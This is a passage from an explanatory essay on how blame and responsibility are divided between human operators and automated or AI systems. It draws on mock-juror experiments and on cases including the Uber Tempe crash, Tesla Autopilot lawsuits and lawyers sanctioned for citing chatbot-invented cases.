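Their proposals would also produce the missing evidence. Deployers could have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted work, and plant known errors to see whether they notice. Suppose a benefits office planted equally difficult errors every month. If officers who only approved recommendations caught fewer each year, while those who also decided some claims unaided showed no decline, that would be good evidence that overseeing had eroded the first group's skill.

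## Experiments on whom people blame

An operator who misses an error may have lacked time, information or practice, but people who judge the operator afterwards may not take this into account. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied these judgments by describing an accident or a lawsuit to members of the public and asking who was at fault. The answers show how people assign blame, which they may do unfairly. Other researchers have asked operators how responsible they feel for their own decisions.

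### Cars with two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about cars that kill a pedestrian. Where a human and a machine shared the driving, one was the primary driver and the other was a secondary driver who watched and could intervene. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death. Ratings of "the machine" could refer to the car or to the company that made it.

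When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Human's rating minus machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories, including cars with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
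| 3 | 389 | Stories in which the car must hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock newspaper articles, with a nationally representative sample | 2.6 |

People blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied greatly. It fell from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 in Study 5, a drop too large to be chance. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a different sample, so the format of the stories can't explain the drop, and the sample is the most likely reason. The best estimate for the American public as a whole is therefore the smallest gap, with ratings of about 69 for the human and 66 for the machine.

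Which driver had the last chance to prevent the death made little difference, but the presence of a human mattered more. In Study 2, participants rated a fully automated car 75.6 for blame, but only 59.5 for the same mistake if a human was supposed to be watching it. A company could therefore reduce the blame it receives by adding a person who does nothing useful. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. The representative sample did not judge a fully automated car, so it is unclear whether the wider public would be as lenient.

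### Handoffs that went wrong

In these stories, the human driver could have prevented the death. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied people who had much less chance of preventing the harm. One experiment was about an accident after a partly self-driving car had handed control to a person, and the other was about a racially biased bail decision that a person had made with the help of an algorithm. Avery counts the bail decision as a handoff too, because the person has to rely on information from the machine that they have no real way of checking.

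Participants eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the person, even when the person could hardly have met any relevant standard of care. They put less on the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it. This pattern, which Avery calls "fumble bias", held whether participants were asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so they did not blame the person in the other stories just for being last in line. Avery's explanation is that people are readier to see an action as the cause of a harm if they think it was morally wrong. Most people don't think a machine can do moral wrong, so they look for the cause in the person. Consistent with this, the more capable of moral judgment participants thought a party was, the more fault they assigned to it. That is only a correlation, and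 participants might also have blamed the person because they expect people to cope with surprises better than machines do.

Whether the blame was unfair depends on how hard it was for the person to do better. Avery cites research showing that inattention, automation bias and lack of practice make people perform poorly when a machine suddenly gives them control. This applies better to the car case than to the bail case, where the person usually has more than a few seconds to think. The person deciding bail faces a difficulty closer to that of the untrained benefits officer.

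The bias may be partly correctable. In a final study, participants who had learned about the problems with handoffs divided the fault more evenly, although Avery says more research is needed.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in an online experiment with American adults. In the scenarios, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug for ovarian cancer or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher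 rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
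|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Larger dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Larger dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The lowest ratings went to doctors who rejected a recommendation for the standard dose, but those doctors had departed from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's influence. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the larger one. Agreeing with the AI thus raised the rating by 1.22 points, and the increase was the same for a doctor who gave the larger dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the larger one raised the rating by only 0.68 points.

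Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern as the earlier study, but by 2023 the protection that the AI's support provided had shrunk by about two-thirds among American participants, to 0.42 points. People may have become more used to seeing AI make mistakes. The two studies also worded the question differently and excluded different shares of their participants, so the change may not reflect a shift in public opinion.

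In all these stories, participants knew that the patient had come to harm, so a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice seemed to have rejected correct advice. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants disapproved of the doctor for overriding a machine or for being wrong when the machine was right. Tobia and colleagues also did not test a version of the story without an AI system, so their experiment could not show whether consulting one makes a doctor more or less likely to be found liable.

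Michael Bernstein and colleagues included such a version in an experiment on radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
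|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist saw no bleed | nearly 75% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who overrode a correct AI much more harshly than one who had no AI. They judged a radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI slightly less harshly than one who had no AI, but with at most about 260 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, probably because knowing it reminded them that scans are hard to read. Bernstein suggests that people who aren't told the error rate tend to assume AI gets everything right.

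In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overridden a correct AI warning about a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a press release from Penn State, one of the universities involved, says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but 74.7% is 41% higher than 52.9%.

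The jurors may have valued the radiologist's extra effort or independent opinion. The experiment can't separate the two, because no juror read about a radiologist who looked twice after the warning. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

A second reading might also protect the radiologist more than the patient. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, participants who decided before seeing the AI's advice were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. So a hospital that adopted second readings could win more lawsuits while missing as many bleeds as before.

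### Whether it is safer to follow the machine

Like Htin's social workers, a doctor can be blamed for either following or overriding a machine, but the mock-juror studies suggest that rejecting correct advice draws more blame than following wrong advice. For a simple case, we can work out how much this should influence a doctor.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two doses that are equally harmful if wrong, and every harmed patient sues. Suppose also that, as in the radiology study, juries find against 75% of doctors who wrongly override the AI and 50% of those who wrongly follow it. If p is the chance that the AI is right, then

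- overriding leads to a lost case with probability 0.75p;
- following leads to a lost case with probability 0.5(1 − p).

The two are equal when p is 0.4. The patient is better off if the doctor overrides whenever p is below 0.5. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore give the patient the worse treatment when p was between 0.4 and 0.5, and would choose correctly otherwise. Even this doctor should override the AI when confident that it is wrong, because unharmed patients have nothing to sue over.

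The distortion is worse when one kind of mistake is much easier to sue over than the other. A radiologist who wrongly reports a bleed may only cause another scan, but one who wrongly dismisses the AI's warning may leave a patient with brain damage and a record showing that the AI was right. The safest course for radiologists is to report anything that they or the AI spots. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

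### What operators feel responsible for

Operators don't necessarily judge themselves the way outsiders do. In the drone experiment mentioned earlier, *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant, an AI system either left all six available or disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

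Participants with one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. This seems reasonable when both actions are good, but a deployer could exploit it by adding a second option that is never worth choosing. Operators might then feel responsible for outcomes they could not improve. Participants with one action also made the best decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the action the AI left them was the right one. Participants with two actions were no more accurate than those with six, so in this task the restriction improved safety only when it left the operator no real choice.

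According to the abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, but the results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. Their views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

An operator's sense of responsibility can also depend on what the employer calls the machine. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. The managers were told that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were otherwise identical.

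The label made no significant difference to the main outcomes across all 813 managers in the analysis. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart of staff or work, and the figures below are for that group. In an earlier survey, 23% of managers said their organisations listed AI agents this way.

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
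| Asked for another review, at a possible cost to themselves | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy measure combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Both fell, but press accounts describe the fall in accuracy as catching 16% fewer errors. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, average accuracy across all managers was nearly the same under the three labels, although Krass also writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers were most careful when they believed a human had done the work.

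Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, quotes Wiles as explaining that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think the mistake is theirs, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it. One manager interviewed for the study described the same thing happening with an AI agent named Kevin.

The affected group probably had fewer than 200 members, divided among three labels. Organisations also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so something else about them might explain why their managers reacted differently. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern. Even if the effect is real, the experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible made managers check less carefully, since both could result from treating the work as somebody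 else's.

Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a named person who answers for its mistakes. That would remove the confusion about whose job it is to check. But naming someone who has 200 files to approve in a day would only establish whom to blame, because that person would not have time to check each file properly.

### Why the answers differ

Avery's participants put most of the fault on people who had relied on a machine, while the mock jurors were more lenient toward doctors who followed one. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups answered different questions. Avery's participants divided fault between a person and a machine, while the jurors in the medical studies judged whether a doctor had acted acceptably. A juror could think a doctor who followed bad advice was more at fault than the software but less at fault than a doctor who had ignored good advice.

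Awad's participants blamed a machine heavily when it alone made a mistake, but Avery's participants put most of the fault on the person even when the machine had largely caused the harm. The person's apparent control may explain the difference. In Awad's stories, the machine overrode a human who was driving safely. In a handoff, the machine has given up control, so the person seems to be in charge when the harm occurs, even if it is too late to prevent it.

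Outsiders and operators also see the same arrangement differently. Adding a human made outsiders blame the machine less, but calling the machine an employee made some managers assign it more responsibility. Students in Douer and Meyer's laboratory thought they had contributed little when they worked with a good machine, but they still accepted responsibility. An operator who comes to blame the machine for mistakes may find that a jury blames the operator.

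Nearly all the studies of outsiders used short written stories. Such stories can state as fact that both drivers made a mistake, but real jurors would have to work out whether they did from disputed evidence. Jurors also hear experts for each side and discuss the case, and many malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. A trial could make people fairer to operators, since information about handoffs and error rates did so in the experiments. It could also make them harsher, because a video of a distracted driver is more upsetting than a paragraph about one.

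Awad and colleagues argue that hypothetical stories mislead mainly when researchers ask people what they would do themselves, and less when researchers ask them to judge others. This gives some reason to trust the direction of the results, but not their size, which changed greatly even between two versions of the same study.

### What blaming an AI can reveal

People do sometimes blame the machine. Many scholars treat this as a mistake that lets the people who built and installed it escape scrutiny. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible. But they argue that people's complaints about it are still useful evidence of what went wrong and who should fix it. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

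| Complaint | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The developer or deployer has explained too little |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken too much authority from people |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The design or use of the system breaks a shared moral or safety standard |

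Killoran and Park's main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care their relatives' doctors had approved, and that the company knew of its 90% error rate but kept using it because few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park want investigators to move from anger at the algorithm to asking who decided to use it and what duties those people had.

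The second kind of complaint is especially relevant to operators. The drone supervisors with only one available action felt less responsible, and they did have less control. If many benefits officers said the system gave them no other option, their employer should check the software and its own rules before dismissing this as an excuse.

But a complaint is only a reason to investigate. If people can't explain a system, the product may be badly documented or they may not have read their letter, and an operator may say "I couldn't change it" to cover up carelessness. The experiments on shared control also suggest that complaints will be least informative where a person has signed the decision, because outsiders then tend to blame that person. The family with the one-off payment might write an angry letter about the officer whose name is on the refusal and never mention the software. An office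 that sorted complaints by type of income, as well as by whom they blamed, would be more likely to notice that the angry letters about different officers were all about lump sums.

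## Who was held responsible after accidents and errors

After a real accident, investigators, journalists, prosecutors and juries can reach different conclusions about the same operator.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

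Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left. They inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much, so they turned off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

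Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse. But the managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times reported that human error was mainly to blame. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant's design and management, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

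Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the reading as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

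Elish thinks the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, but she argues that the airline industry had left them badly prepared. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft instead of flying by hand. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but French prosecutors later put both Air France and Airbus on trial for manslaughter.

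People usually pick a scapegoat to protect themselves, but an operator can end up in a moral crumple zone without anyone planning it, because of the way an organisation defines failure. US regulators, for example, treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A bad handover then does not count as an autopilot fault, so an investigator who looks for the part that malfunctioned will find only the pilot. A benefits office could accidentally shift blame onto its officers in the same way if its error log had a code for "officer mistake" but none for the software.

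Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed commands quickly, which triggered a software fault, and the screen then indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, whereas reporters wrote about the operators at Three Mile Island within days.

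Elish reexamines famous accidents using the official reports and American press coverage. Her cases can show that operators sometimes take too much blame and how that happens, but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. Avery's experiments, in which participants mostly faulted the person after a handoff, are better evidence that the tendency is general. Elish's term also doesn't settle whether a particular operator deserved blame. Judging that first requires establishing how much the operator knew and could control, and few accidents have left as much evidence about this as the one in Tempe, Arizona.

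### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and camera footage.

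| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
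| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause in braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph.

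Uber's engineers deliberately added the pause in braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

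The car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's own system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic, but a British research centre got similar results when it recreated the crash on a track with a dummy.

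Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then removed the second person, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet that made recording simpler. Vasquez had begun her training in a two-person crew.

### How far Vasquez was at fault

The case against Vasquez is strong. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included a closed course where motorised dummies moved into the road. She had completed the same route 73 times. She could take control at any moment by braking or steering. Uber banned phones at the wheel and dismissed people for using them. Yet the NTSB found that she had placed a phone in the console before setting off and that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time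 the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, put the time at only 1.8 seconds. They argued that the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop.

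That subtraction understates how long Vasquez had to start braking. The car took 3.9 seconds to reach Herzberg without hard braking, and would have taken longer if it had braked hard. It was 243 feet away when it left the bend, and at 44 mph it needed about 70 feet to stop, based on the braking figures in the NTSB's report. An attentive driver could therefore have waited more than two and a half seconds before braking and still have stopped in time.

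Kratter and Morrison offered a better defence, arguing that prosecutors had wrongly invited the grand jury to compare Vasquez with somebody driving an ordinary car rather than with somebody else monitoring an automated one. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that people who supervise self-driving cars perform much worse than people who drive. It criticises the NTSB's investigators for describing this effect but still naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

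This would be a good excuse for an operator who was trying to watch the road and reacted late, but it is weaker for one who brought a distraction. The NTSB describes Vasquez's inattention as a deliberate choice and also as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. Both can be true, since boredom makes a phone more tempting. But she got the phone out about 15 minutes before the drive began. Like a drunk driver, she is responsible because of an earlier decision that she could easily have made differently.

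Her lawyers also said she did not know, as Uber did, that the company had disabled the Volvo's braking, that its system was not programmed to expect jaywalkers, and that the system would pause before braking. If so, she probably underestimated the danger of looking away. Still, she did not need to know which hazards the system would miss, because Uber employed her on the assumption that it would miss some. According to the motion, she had never encountered a jaywalker on this route, but she and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing.

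The facts about the phone are still disputed. In ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*, her lawyers say she was monitoring work messages on her work phone while the show streamed on another phone. That would shift some blame to Uber if it expected operators to read messages while the car was moving. But the lawyers' account is hard to reconcile with her own interview, in which she said her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

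### What happened to Uber

Uber had good reason to expect that operators would look at their phones. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras pointed at operators, but the company still identified 18 who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. During the same period, it stopped putting a second person in the car. That person might have spotted Herzberg, and might have discouraged the operator from using a phone. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also did that job.

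The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's light regulation and Herzberg's crossing, which it thought might have been due to methamphetamine. The agency does not assign legal fault, so the order of its findings does not rank guilt. Kratter and Morrison still treated it as a ranking in Vasquez's defence, arguing that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns".

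Uber's later changes show what it could have done earlier. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the pause and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company also restricted its testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

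The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reason in her one-page letter. She returned the case to the original office and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

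A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers tried to send the case back to the grand jury, arguing that prosecutors had withheld evidence about Uber's failures, but a judge refused. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 adds that the plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, so the prosecution never had to prove that her inattention caused the death. No trial jury heard the argument about the phones.

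Vasquez had the training, the view of the road and the power to stop the car, so it was fair to hold her responsible for ignoring the road. But it was unfair to treat her as the only person who might be responsible, because Uber's managers also had knowledge and control, and they had months to act rather than seconds. The idea of the crumple zone applies to her case only in a limited sense, because she was at fault, but her fault did draw attention away from the managers' fault.

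### Drivers who relied on Autopilot

Vasquez was an employee testing an unfinished system, but most people who supervise a car's software bought the car themselves. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, for example, have to keep watching the road while it steers and controls speed, and they have no employer to train them or to blame for the workload.

In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, went through a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, but nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla.

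Riad could see the road and brake, and he needed no special knowledge of software to stop at a red light. A hand on the wheel may have satisfied the car's attention check, but it did not show that he was paying attention. He might have believed the car would stop for the light. How far that excuses him depends on what Tesla had led him to expect, which was hard to establish in a criminal case against the driver alone.

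A civil jury can divide the fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami considered an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

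McGee admitted trusting the car too much. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, and stressed that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to expect too much of it.

The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share of that was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which made up more than four-fifths of the company's total bill.

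The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there was no legal basis for punishing Tesla because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. The percentages alone do not support that conclusion, because punitive damages depend on the company's own conduct, which can be very bad even when someone else contributes more to the crash. The group also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would justify reversal if the judges agreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, also wants the court to reject any duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.

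The jury reached the 33% figure by judgment, not with a formula like those researchers have proposed for measuring an operator's share. Another jury might have chosen 10% or 50%. But by dividing the fault at all, the jury held Tesla responsible for the design without excusing McGee for looking away.

Responsibility would be divided differently if the driver had overridden the software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver in Texas who crashed into a family's home, killing a 76-year-old grandmother. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. On those facts, the software contributed much less, unless the car's design or behavior had confused the driver about which pedal or mode was in use.

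### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Blame is easier to justify when a lawyer files a document citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. The lawyer is qualified, has a professional duty not to mislead the court, and can look up whether a case exists. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies having made reasonable inquiries into its legal basis.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). One New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the document without checking the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He criticized the lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after the other side said it could not find them, but he did not consider using AI improper in itself.

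Courts have since become less patient with lawyers who say they did not know chatbots could do this. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that contained fabricated quotations. The judges indicated that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more candid about what had happened. In these cases the courts punished both the failure to check and the lawyer's conduct afterward.

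Suppose a junior lawyer has to finish a document by midnight and the firm has told everyone to use its AI tool. The deadline is a weaker excuse than the rushed benefits officer's daily target. If the document cites 20 cases and each takes two minutes to find in a database, the junior needs 40 minutes to confirm that they all exist. A junior without 40 minutes can delete any unchecked citations. The benefits officer can't drop unchecked files, because an applicant is waiting for a decision on each one.

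Time matters more for subtler errors. If the AI has summarised a real case wrongly, the case may take an hour to read, and a junior may lack the experience to spot the mistake. A firm that leaves no time for this reading deserves much of the blame.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court dealt with a very junior barrister who had relied on cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to draft the document, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the citations. They found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and because there were questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. They referred her to her regulator. It seems right that her inexperience reduced the penalty but did not remove the fault, since even a student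 knows that a cited case has to exist.

Senior lawyers who sign a colleague's work can be held responsible for its errors. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. A lawyer had drafted the motion with his firm's AI tool, and a judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because they had allowed their signatures to go on the motion without reading it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama thought that fines were no longer a sufficient deterrent, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case. One of them was the head of the team, who had not inserted the false citations himself. She did not sanction the firm.

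A supervisor does not have to repeat all of a junior's research. It can be reasonable to rely on a colleague known to be careful who says the citations have been checked. The signers in Wyoming had not asked whether they had been. A supervisor who signs work unread and set the deadline that kept the junior from checking it is at fault for both, and may deserve a heavier penalty than the junior.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

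On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received warnings from satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov knew the system unusually well. He was an engineer who had worked on its procedures, and he knew that the military had rushed it into service. He also reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles so soon after a launch. He later said that he had not been sure, and put the odds at about even.

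He had only a few minutes, because a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive and the Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide what to do. He had less discretion than popular accounts suggest. He could not launch anything, only assess the warning and report it, and others might have questioned the alarm even if he had passed it on as genuine. But his superiors expected a judgment from him, and nobody had set him a target for the number of warnings he confirmed.

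People remember Petrov as a hero because he was right. If five missiles had been on their way, the same reasoning from the same evidence would have looked like a catastrophic failure to follow procedure. This is a reason to judge operators by what they knew and did at the time, which jurors in the radiology experiments struggled to do. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, and he replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

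Petrov's success does not show that a person in the loop is generally a reliable safeguard. He faced one dramatic warning that he had reasons to doubt, while an officer who approves 200 files a day sees ordinary recommendations that are nearly all correct.

### The cases side by side

| Person | Qualification | Time | Authority | Information | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Trained plant staff | Minutes for the first decisions, amid many alarms | Could override the safety systems | Misleading readings | The operators, in much of the early coverage |
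| Air France 447 pilots | Licensed, but two had little practice without automation | About four minutes | Full control of the aircraft | No reliable airspeed, confusing warnings | The pilots, in the American press; prosecutors in France tried both companies |
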